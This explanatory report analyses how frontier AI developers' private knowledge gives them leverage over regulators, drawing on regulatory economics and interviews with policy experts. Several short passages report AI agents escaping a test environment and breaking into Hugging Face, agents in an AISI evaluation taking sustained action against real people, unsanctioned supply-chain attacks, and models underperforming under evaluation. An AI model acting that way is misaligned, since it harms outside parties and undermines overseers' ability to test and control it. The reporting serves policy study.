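# Information asymmetry as a source of regulatory leverage for frontier AI developers

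## What do AI developers know that regulators do not?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each knows a good deal about its own models that regulators do not, including what the training data contains and the results of unpublished tests. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

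The gap matters for regulation because developers can use their knowledge to bargain with regulators. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that almost all expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies that governments want to regulate. The few people who understand the subject can therefore influence the rules.

This worry contains three claims. The first is that developers use their private knowledge to shape what the rules say. The second is that they set the compliance baseline, the level of conduct a rule treats as sufficient, because officials have little besides company practice to copy. The third is that they steer governments towards voluntary arrangements, which a company may decline or leave without legal penalty. All three describe regulatory leverage, the ability of a regulated company to move rules or enforcement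 towards what it prefers. But one can be true without the others, since a developer might supply the baseline for a law it did not want.

### The basic concepts

In the economics of contracts, a principal is a party that wants something done, and an agent is the party it relies on to do it. If a legislature wants new AI models checked for hacking ability and leaves the check to OpenAI, the legislature is the principal and OpenAI is the agent. In AI, the agent also produces most of the evidence the principal would use to judge it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that the public relies on large developers to find out what cutting-edge AI can do. They expect this to continue for the foreseeable future, even with robust regulation and a far larger auditing industry.

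Adverse selection is the problem that the principal cannot see what type of agent it faces. Suppose two developers both tell a regulator that a mandatory three-month test would ruin them. One is right. The other has spare staff and could absorb the delay, but has every reason to keep quiet about it. Since the regulator cannot tell them apart, a single rule will be too harsh on one or too soft on the other. (Formal models of regulation start from this predicament.)

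Moral hazard is the problem that a principal cannot see what its agent does. When a developer reports that its testers found no dangerous capability in a new model, a regulator cannot tell from that statement whether they searched for weeks or for an afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, warns against treating such a finding as proof of low risk. Testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

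Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Von Knebel borrows Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which leaves it with a much worse rule than it could have had. His AI example is the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance from its guidelines, and critics accused it of "ethics washing". But the companies' influence in that case seems to have come from their seats on the panel, not from knowledge that only they had. Donations and the prospect of a well-paid job can also sway officials, so proof of industry influence doesn't show that private knowledge produced it.

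### Five kinds of private knowledge

Developers' most obvious advantage is that they know more than regulators about what their models can do, especially the models they have not released. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests of an unreleased model, Astra, could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Critical is the higher of two tiers in OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and respond to them. Anyone without a private briefing learned of this only when OpenAI chose to publish it.

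Officials have two other ways to learn about capabilities. A government laboratory can test a model before release if the developer provides it, and can test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without permission. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, so they offer a delayed view of what closed models could do. The institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

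The performance of safeguards is harder to check because the developer usually designs the tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An official could try similar attacks through an ordinary account, but would not learn how often the safeguards fail across millions of real conversations or how well the company identifies high-risk accounts. Some of this secrecy protects the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers may publish less about a system because criminals and hostile states could use the details to break its safeguards.

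Incidents leave more traces outside the company, since the victim may be somebody else. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports a panel discussion in which Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, said that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the 91-page report on the incident unpaid and without all the relevant files. OpenAI supplied them with $400,000 in model credits. "We don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems," Frazier said. Outsiders also could not readily check how OpenAI's normal safeguards would have performed. OpenAI had turned them off as part of its testing procedure, and its view of how they would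 have performed, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), rests on its own retrospective tests.

California now requires developers to report a critical safety incident to state officials within 15 days, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted frontier AI legislation, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But an incident report covers a failure after the fact, and officials learn little from it about the months of ordinary operation that led to the failure.

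Those months matter most for a company's internal use of its models, which officials see least. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and academic studies even if its maker doesn't cooperate, but a model that only employees use generates none of these. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run internal versions with fewer restrictions and can give them permissions no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. California and New York require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But regulators don't get the underlying test data, and neither statute defines the "extensive" internal use on which some of the duties depend.

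Kwon and Casper also describe a gap in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and a model used only inside a company would give them no reason to ask. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. One remedy is to specify in advance what developers must report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four categories: the capabilities of internal models, their usage, the safety measures around them and their governance.

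The true cost of compliance gets less attention than the other four, although it may matter most in a negotiation. A developer knows its payroll, its testing budget and roughly what a month's delay would do to its revenue. The reports that Kwon and Casper describe cover risk but not costs, so officials must rely heavily on what companies tell them during consultations. Von Knebel points out that a company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only the evidence that suits it. Officials can partly check a company's claims about cost against what its competitors do, because a developer will struggle to call a test unaffordable if another already runs it voluntarily.

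Even the developer's cost estimate is partly a guess, because it depends on details that nobody has settled when the bargaining starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law that applies above some threshold of training computation. The cost would depend on whether failed training runs count towards the threshold, and whether the computation used to make synthetic training data does. Companies would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, regulators might respond by auditing their training practices, and the burden on both could be far larger than the text of the law suggests.

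### Secrecy, complexity and shared ignorance

Officials can lack knowledge for three reasons, which policy arguments often conflate. A company may be keeping a fact secret, it may have disclosed the fact to officials who cannot interpret it, or perhaps nobody knows it, including the company.

Training data is a clear example of information that developers keep secret. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold it, such as intellectual property and security, but add that withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed material. A legal duty to disclose would address this kind of secrecy, at least in theory.

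Extra disclosure would do much less about complexity. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate is public, but to judge it, an official would need to know how skilled the simulated attackers were, whether they could keep trying after a refusal, and how closely the test requests resemble real ones. An agency without staff who can ask such questions has to rely on the company's explanation of the number. Von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to hire those people because private employers pay more. Extra disclosure can even make the problem worse by giving a small staff more to read.

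Some facts about frontier models are unknown to developers and regulators alike. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and Bengio and colleagues report that existing tests do not reliably reveal dangerous capabilities before release. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than they do elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a model's capabilities may even be "fundamentally indeterminate" during training. The developer has no informational advantage on such questions, but it may still get its way if the regulator bears the burden of proof, because the side with that burden loses when the facts remain uncertain.

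Developers choose what to investigate, and this shifts the boundary between what they keep secret and what they do not know. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" to avoid looking for them. This would be another case of moral hazard, because a company that avoided looking would be as ignorant as the regulator about its model, but only the company would know how little it had looked.

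### Knowledge that governments produce themselves

Officials can sometimes test models themselves instead of waiting for companies to tell them things. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no weak path that the institute had planted for the model to find, and its design followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

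The task was to gain administrator control of the network's research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small and weakly defended network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the new simulation to hold for much longer.

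A state produced this knowledge about capability with its own test and staff, and it gave officials something to compare with a company's claim. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, and the institute said its results support that rating.

The result depended on access from OpenAI, however. For four days in mid-November, the institute had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet public and had its cyber safeguards disabled, which only the developer could supply. Because the safeguards were disabled, the results show what the models can do without restraints, and AISI states that they do not reflect performance in public use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats: the network was small, no security team responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than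 the institute had intended. The exercise reduced the developer's advantage in one of the five kinds of private knowledge, and only for one company's models, although the institute expects to test those of other laboratories.

Government testing is most useful when it casts doubt on what a developer has published. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models. The two findings come from different tests and may both be correct, but an official who had read only OpenAI's document would not have known about the more frequent attacks.

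Running such tests is itself dangerous. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened restrictions on the agents' internet access and set up live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause overlapped with the weeks when OpenAI was publishing its own safety results for GPT-6 Astra.

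## How does private knowledge become bargaining power?

Officials can test what an AI model does, but they can't use those tests to learn what a rule would cost the company that has to follow it, so they depend largely on the company for that information. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, often with telephone and electricity monopolies in mind. Their economic models show how a company can gain from officials' ignorance without lying.

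### A safeguard that costs 4 or 14

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make an AI developer install a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of harm to the public. The safeguard would cost the developer either $4 million or $14 million, and only the developer knows which. A mandate would leave society $6 million better off if the cost is $4 million, but $4 million worse off if it is $14 million.

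A regulator that knew the safeguard's cost would mandate it at 4 but not at 14. A regulator that doesn't know the cost has to weigh a net gain of 6 if it is 4 against a net loss of 4 if it is 14. If p is the probability that the cost is 14, the expected gain from a mandate is 6 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 6 − 10p. This is positive only when p is below 0.6, so a regulator that believes p exceeds 0.6 does not mandate the safeguard.

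Now suppose the regulator puts p at 0.7 and the true cost is 4. The regulator leaves the developer alone, and the public goes without protection worth 10. Without having to lobby, threaten or even speak, the developer saves the 4 it would have had to spend if the regulator had known the true cost. That 4 is its information rent, the gain a party makes only because others do not know what it knows.

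The regulator's uncertainty can also hurt a developer. At p = 0.5 the expected gain from a mandate is 1, so the regulator imposes it, and a developer whose cost is 14 must spend 14 on something worth 10. That developer would like to prove its cost, but a low-cost developer would also claim a cost of 14, so the regulator has no reason to believe either. In this example, private knowledge benefits only a low-cost developer, and only when an uncertain regulator does nothing.

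This gives developers a reason to try to influence the estimate of p. A developer only needs to move the official estimate from 0.55 to 0.65, without convincing anyone that the cost is 14, and outsiders will find it hard to say that 0.65 is wrong. In an old industry, an official could estimate p from past cases, but frontier AI has few.

A regulator could also decide without relying on such estimates. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study a regulator seeking a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances. One way to find such a policy is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Mandating the safeguard when it costs 14 wastes 4, while failing to mandate it when it costs 4 wastes 6. A regulator choosing between the two on this basis would mandate the safeguard, whatever the developer said about p. The developer loses its advantage because the regulator has changed the burden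 of proof, even though the facts and the uncertainty are the same as before.

### Paying for the truth

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) gave this problem its standard form. A monopoly knows its own costs, while the regulator has only a belief about how likely each cost level is. The regulator cares about both consumers' gains and the firm's profit. It commits in advance to a price and subsidy for each cost the firm might report, then asks the firm to report its cost.

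The regulator has to set prices and subsidies that give the firm no reason to misreport its costs. A low-cost firm can always pretend to be a high-cost one, so the regulator must leave it at least as much profit as it would make by pretending. The profit the regulator gives up to get a truthful report is called the information rent.

Suppose the high cost in the example is 8 instead of 14, so that the safeguard is worth having either way, and the regulator pays for it. If the regulator offers 8, the developer accepts whatever its cost, but a low-cost developer makes a profit of 4. If it offers 4, a low-cost developer accepts and makes no profit, while a high-cost one refuses and the public loses a worthwhile safeguard. A regulator that cared only about the public's side would get 2 for certain from the high offer, or 6 from the low offer with probability 1 − p, the chance that the developer's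 cost is low. It should therefore make the low offer when p is below two thirds, even though it will sometimes get nothing.

Baron and Myerson's regulator can also vary how much the firm produces. It has firms that report high costs produce less than it would want if it knew those reports were true, which makes exaggerating costs less profitable. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends the analysis to a monopoly that also chooses the quality of its product. In this model, both quantity and quality are lower when the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs. If safeguards count as part of a product's quality, one result of the regulator's ignorance is weaker safeguards.

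The two-cost example simplifies Baron and Myerson's model by using two possible costs instead of a range, and a yes-or-no mandate instead of a schedule of prices. Its most important simplification is that it rules out payments. If the regulator could offer 5 for the safeguard, a developer with a cost of 4 would accept, one with a cost of 14 would refuse, and both choices would be right for society. A fee of 9 on any developer without the safeguard would also work, because the low-cost developer would rather spend 4 on the safeguard and the high-cost one would rather pay the fee. So the developer's leverage in the example comes partly from the regulator's limited tools, and not only from the regulator not knowing the developer's cost.

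Many real regulators have crude tools. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) reworks Baron and Myerson's model for a regulator that cannot pay or charge the firm. It sets out conditions under which the best policy is a price cap, a single limit that applies whatever the firm's costs are, and shows that the best cap can be so tight that a firm with very high costs shuts down. The equivalent in AI would be a rule that some developers could meet only by withdrawing a model. A regulator might be right to adopt such a rule even though it would have made an exception for those developers if it had known their costs.

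Private knowledge doesn't always produce a bad bargain for the public, and the size of the information gap alone doesn't determine who gains from it. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) models a firm that knows more than its regulator about customer demand but not about costs. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use its knowledge entirely in the public's interest, but if each extra unit costs less, the regulator gets no benefit from that knowledge.

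### Advice that nobody can check

Officials often hold a consultation and ask developers about their costs. In the two-cost example this is useless, because a developer would answer "14" whatever its true cost. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about job interviews, where all applicants will say they are good workers if the employer asks.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out when an expert's unverifiable claims can carry information. The expert knows a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The best-known version of the model is the "uniform-quadratic" case. Let t be the amount of leeway in a testing rule that would be best for the public, from 0 (the strictest rule) to 1 (the loosest), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows t. The regulator chooses the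 actual leeway, a, and wants it as close to t as possible, so its loss is (a − t)². The developer always wants a bit more leeway than is best for the public, so its loss is (a − t − b)², where b is its bias.

The developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If t is 0.25 and b is 0.1, and the regulator believed every report, the developer would report 0.35 and get the rule it wanted. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1 from every report. The developer would then add 0.2, and the exact figures would soon mean nothing.

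But a vague report can be honest. Suppose the developer can only answer "low" or "high", and the regulator grants leeway equal to the average t that the answer implies. With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line between the two answers is t = 0.3, so "low" brings leeway of 0.15 and "high" brings 0.65. A developer whose t is 0.25 would like leeway of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it answers "low". It would still like to exaggerate slightly, but answering "high" would exaggerate too much.

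The same reasoning shows how much bias makes even a two-answer message uninformative. Call the dividing line x. The two answers then bring leeway of x/2 and (1 + x)/2. A developer exactly on the line must be indifferent between them, so its ideal, x + b, must lie halfway between the two. That gives x = 1/2 − 2b. As the bias grows, x falls, reaching zero at b = 1/4, where no developer would answer "low". With a bias of 1/4 or more, no message can be informative, and the regulator does best to choose 0.5, as it would have done without asking. A small bias allows finer answers, with up to seven categories at b = 0.01.

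This limits how far experts can sway officials. An official who knows how biased a developer is will discount what it says, and a very biased developer will have no influence through advice. It can still have leverage. In the two-cost example at p = 0.7, the developer saves 4 even though nobody believes what it says, because the regulator won't act without better information. Advice adds to a developer's power mainly when officials underestimate its bias, perhaps because they mistake its engineers for neutral experts.

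A developer's advice becomes more useful when the developer has something to gain from the rule. Suppose a mandate would also bind the developer's rivals, and that binding them is worth 5 to the developer. A low-cost developer would gain 1 overall from the mandate and a high-cost one would lose 9, so both have reason to tell the truth about their costs. If binding the rivals were worth only 3, the low-cost developer would lose 1 and would again claim a cost of 14.

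*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of talk with models of disclosure, in which a company can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Test results that outsiders can reproduce fit the disclosure models, while a forecast of what a rule would cost is much closer to talk.

### An agency that can hide what it finds

The discussion so far has treated the regulator as a single body, but legislatures usually leave the details to an agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991) asked what happens when the agency knows more than the legislature and the firm can do the agency favours. Tirole (1990) presented a simplified version in a French lecture, *L'économie politique de la réglementation*.

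The firm in Tirole's model has either an efficient or an inefficient technology, and it can also lower its costs by working harder. The legislature sees the final cost but can't tell how much of it is due to technology and how much to effort, so it relies on an agency to investigate. The agency sometimes discovers which technology the firm has and sometimes learns nothing. Any discovery comes with proof, so the agency can't invent one, but it can pretend to have found nothing.

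If the agency learns nothing, an efficient firm earns an information rent by passing as an inefficient one and exerting less effort. The rent grows with the gap between the efficient and inefficient technologies, and it disappears if the agency reports that the firm is efficient. The efficient firm therefore has a motive to offer officials something in return for their silence. Tirole's examples are jobs after they leave the agency and no complaints about how they run the industry. An inefficient firm has no such motive because it has no rent to protect.

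In the two-cost example with p at 0.7, the legislature will not mandate the safeguard unless somebody proves that it is cheap. Suppose the agency finds proof that the cost is 4. The developer would spend up to 4 to suppress it. Favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so suppose that each 1 of benefit to an official costs the developer 2. An official can then get at most 2 for staying quiet. The legislature would get the truth if it rewarded the agency with slightly more than 2 for each such finding, and this would be worthwhile because the mandate is worth 6 to society.

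Tirole's legislature rewards the agency in this way. It also gives the firm weaker incentives to reduce its costs, which cuts the firm's potential rent and leaves it less to protect. The firm has power in the sense that the threat of collusion changes the rules, but Tirole concludes that this power hurts the firm, because the legislature expects the collusion and designs the rules around it.

The two-cost example shows why. Suppose the agency learns the true cost half the time, reports it when it is 14 and hides it when it is 4. If the legislature knew this, then whenever the agency claimed not to know the cost, the probability that it was 14 would fall from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. That is below 0.6, so the legislature would mandate the safeguard. Hiding the truth would no longer save a low-cost developer anything, and a high-cost developer whose cost the agency had not learned would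 have to pay 14.

Tirole warns from his model that a lack of visible collusion can mislead anyone looking for evidence of capture. If the legislature has designed rules that remove the incentive to collude, observers will see no collusion and may wrongly conclude that it was never much of a threat. He adds that if most officials are honest, the legislature may tolerate collusion by the few corrupt ones rather than pay every official a reward.

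In the best-known result, Laffont and Tirole find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by the information gap between the industry and Congress. A group that benefits from well-informed regulation wants the agency to report what it knows, which an honest agency would do anyway. A group that benefits from Congress's ignorance has a reason to buy the agency's silence, and it will offer more when that ignorance is worth more to it. Such groups therefore gain influence as the information gap widens.

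Groups other than companies can also benefit when the legislature is uninformed. Tirole imagines people living next to a polluting project. The legislature would approve the project if it knew the costs, but without that knowledge it would approve it only if the firm were efficient. The neighbours therefore gain if the agency hides evidence that the firm is inefficient, because the project is then rejected. If the project reduced pollution instead, they would want the legislature to be informed and would have no power in this sense.

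In the two-cost example, the default determines who is in the neighbours' position. At p = 0.5, the legislature mandates the safeguard unless someone proves that it costs 14. A low-cost developer then gains nothing from the agency's silence, but a campaign group that wants the safeguard whatever it costs does, because silence keeps the mandate in place. The developer benefits from the legislature's ignorance only when the legislature will not act without proof. A rule that put the burden of proof on developers would also make the most difference in that case.

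### An agency that learns only from the firm

Laffont and Tirole's agency can at least investigate for itself. McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, considers fields so complex that officials struggle to build any expertise of their own. A legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. McCarty finds that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. He also finds that the firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. (Models in which companies regulate themselves to head off a law are a separate branch of theory.)

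A developer may avoid research that would make a safeguard cheaper if it fears that the agency would then require the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is known to cost 14 today, so nobody requires it. The developer could spend 1 on research that would lower the cost to 4 and also improve its products by 3. If a strict agency would then mandate the safeguard, the developer would end up with 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, so it doesn't do the research and the agency never learns that a cheaper method exists. If a lenient agency would require nothing, the developer does the research and gains 2, but the public still has no safeguard. A moderate agency could require a lighter safeguard that costs 1. The developer would still gain 1 from the research, and the public would get some protection.

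In this example, delegation fails if the agency is very strict, because the developer is discouraged from producing the knowledge the agency needs. It also fails if the agency is very friendly to the developer, because the developer can then do what it would have done anyway. Both failures depend on the agency having no other way to get that knowledge. A legislature that expects either failure gains nothing by delegating, and may do better with a crude rule that requires no expertise, such as a ban or a decision not to regulate.

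*Regulation with rationed information or delegation* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion about price regulation. A government can encourage investment and still benefit consumers by appointing a regulator who favours the industry enough, but not too much. This is hard to do if the government can't tell in advance how much each candidate favours the industry.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, apply McCarty's argument to claims of regulatory capture. Outcomes in a complex field may favour industry even when regulators sincerely pursue the public interest, simply because they need industry's information. Such an outcome may even be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. They add that complexity doesn't always create this problem, and point to American drug regulation, where the information that regulation generates outweighs it. Drug companies have to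 submit trial results before they can sell a product, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for them to volunteer what they know.

### Influence without secrets

The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* explained industry influence without relying on hidden facts about the company. Its central thesis, quoted in Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), is that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. According to Tirole, such theories hold that a group's power depends on how much it has at stake and how easily it can organise and do favours for officials.

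Suppose everybody knows that the safeguard costs the developer $4 million and is worth $10 million to a country of 300 million people. Each person would gain about 3 cents. Few people would write to a legislator over 3 cents, but the company has good reason to hire a lobbyist over $4 million. Publishing the company's accounts would eliminate its information rent but not this kind of influence, so it is important to know which kind a developer has.

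Tirole thinks theories like Stigler's leave out too much. He argues that if everyone had perfect information, voters and courts could control politicians, politicians could control agencies, and agencies could control firms. That would seem to leave pressure groups with little to do. So lobbying may also depend on hidden facts, though about what officials did and why rather than about the cost of a safeguard. But this argument seems to overlook incentives, since a voter who knew everything would still have only 3 cents at stake and so little reason to act.

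Stigler's theory also fits some of the evidence poorly. Shapiro notes that such theories cannot explain laws that protect the public over the strong objections of the companies affected. Moss and Carpenter suspect that fully captured regulators are very rare, if they exist at all. One supposed example is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which many have attributed to established broadcasters trying to keep competitors out. But every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision, and there is no evidence that the broadcasters applied improper pressure.

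Shapiro himself gives information a larger role. He argues that agencies can end up adopting industry's preferred policies even when their officials want to protect the public, because companies dominate the information that reaches them. He would therefore presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what the industry proposes, and leave the agency to defend its choices. But in McCarty's model, a public-spirited agency in a complex field would show the same pattern. The presumption might still be a good way to make agencies explain themselves, but a run of industry-friendly decisions is weak evidence that a company exploited its private knowledge.

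### The case for staying close to industry

Keeping companies at a distance can make it harder for regulators to get the information they need from them. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that a company has more incentive to share what it knows with a friendly regulator than with one looking for someone to punish. She adds that a good relationship gives companies less reason to answer a legal demand for information by flooding the regulator with material.

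Reiss's main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Since 1975 the agency has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in exchange for a promise not to punish them, with exceptions for matters such as crimes. In 2001 it adopted a regulation that exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests. One study estimated that the programmes had produced about 900,000 reports. The US Government Accountability Office found that such data contain information the agency could not get any other way. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, though Reiss says she cannot show that the reports caused this.

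The FAA's promise resembles the payments in Baron and Myerson's model, except that the regulator offers leniency instead of money. In the two-cost example with p at 0.7, a developer that admits to a cost of 4 will have to spend 4, so it keeps quiet. Suppose any developer that admits to the low cost and installs the safeguard gets a concession worth slightly more than 4, such as faster approval of its next product. A low-cost developer would then admit its cost, and a high-cost developer would not pretend to have a low one because it would have to spend 14 to get the concession. The public gains 10 minus whatever it loses from the concession, which is worthwhile if faster approval is reasonably safe.

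This only works if the regulator uses what it learns. Reiss also describes how an FAA inspector warned of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003. The agency did nothing, because the official in charge was close to the airline's senior management. FAA staff let the airline keep flying planes with known problems and even warned it about inspections. The Food and Drug Administration also had the information it needed in 2000, when it was preparing advice on mercury in fish. An official there admitted that the staff had designed the danger categories so that canned tuna would count as low, to protect its market share.

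Closeness to industry can give a regulator more information but also make it less willing to act. Reiss regards the balance between these effects as an empirical question that researchers have neglected, and thinks the answer depends on the realistic alternatives in each case. A common suggestion is to include a public interest group in the regulatory process. She doubts that a suitable group will always exist, since following a technical field for years takes money and staff, and thinks the industry may win over the group too.

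### How well do AI developers fit these models?

The assumption that regulators cannot pay for the truth fits AI reasonably well. The frontier AI laws in California and New York impose duties on developers without paying them to comply, so officials cannot make the simple offer of 5 that would solve the two-cost problem. The assumption that regulators keep their promises fits less well. Baron and Myerson's firm reports its cost because it knows how the regulator will respond. An AI developer that admits today that a test is cheap cannot be sure that the legislature won't demand three more like it next year, so it has a stronger reason to stay quiet than the firm in the model.

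McCarty assumes that an agency can learn only by watching the firm. That assumption is too strong for models' hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute could test for itself, but about right for compliance costs and internal use, which officials have no comparable way to learn about.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator knows which way the expert is biased and by how much. A monopoly wants higher prices, but what an AI developer wants from a safety rule is less clear. It may want no rule, or a strict one that its rivals would struggle to meet. An official who guesses wrong will adjust the developer's advice in the wrong direction.

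All these models assume that the company knows the relevant facts, but AI developers often don't. Suppose neither side knows whether the safeguard costs 4 or 14, and both put p, the probability of the higher cost, at 0.7. The regulator still doesn't mandate it. The developer is better off than under a mandate, but it earns no information rent because it has no information to hide. Disclosure rules would achieve nothing for the same reason. Somebody would have to find out the cost, for example by running a trial. A trial has a 30% chance of revealing a low cost and leading to a mandate worth 6, so it is worth 1.8 to society. The developer faces the same 30% chance of having to spend 4, so it would pay up to 1.2 to prevent the trial. If the public wants to know the cost, it will probably have to pay for the trial itself or require the developer to run one.

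Most developers are probably somewhere in between, with an estimate that is better than the regulator's but still unreliable. This gives them some private information to exploit and some reason not to improve their estimate.

The models mostly describe a monopoly, while frontier AI developers compete. Tirole explains that competition generally lowers information rents, because a regulator can compare one firm's performance with another's. Each developer therefore benefits if the others keep quiet about their costs, but a developer that would gain 5 from seeing its rivals bound by the rule has a strong reason to disclose its own. Comparison is less useful when the developers differ a lot. For example, a three-month delay might do little harm to a developer with a long lead but a lot to one that is struggling to catch up.

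The true cost of a rule can also depend on whether a developer's rivals must follow it. A three-month test might cost a developer 14 units if its rivals could release their models in the meantime, but only 4 if they had to run the test too. If an official asks only what the test would cost, the developer can honestly give whichever figure it prefers.

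## Is there evidence that developers use their knowledge to shape AI policy?

Developers try to influence AI policy, but nobody has measured how much any rule changed because officials lacked a fact that a developer had. Researchers have interviewed policy experts, classified news stories, counted the sources in public comments and compared draft rules with companies' demands. Most of this work covers industry influence in general, and private knowledge is only one possible source of it.

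### What policy experts report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied regulatory capture in AI through 17 interviews with experts in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They held the interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

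Under their test, a policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it, so successful lobbying for a good rule does not qualify. Harm to the public interest is hard to judge, since the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10. Information management, which covers withholding facts, sharing them selectively and giving officials misleading ones, came up in nine. Information overload, or giving officials more material than they can process, came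 up in only one.

Information management comes closest of these to a developer exploiting what it knows. As examples of withheld information, interviewees cited OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, companies not revealing what their training data contained, and companies claiming to have no information about their data suppliers' labour practices. One interviewee also described selective release, in which companies promoted examples of responsible AI use to suggest that regulation was less necessary. But none of these examples shows an official asking for a fact, failing to get it and writing a weaker rule as a result.

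Some interviewees described an advantage that companies get from complexity rather than secrecy. One said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Another thought that congressional offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. If so, ignorance can lead to rules that are too harsh as well as too lenient. But companies fund some of the technical staff in government, so it is hard to know whether better information or industry sympathies made those offices more moderate.

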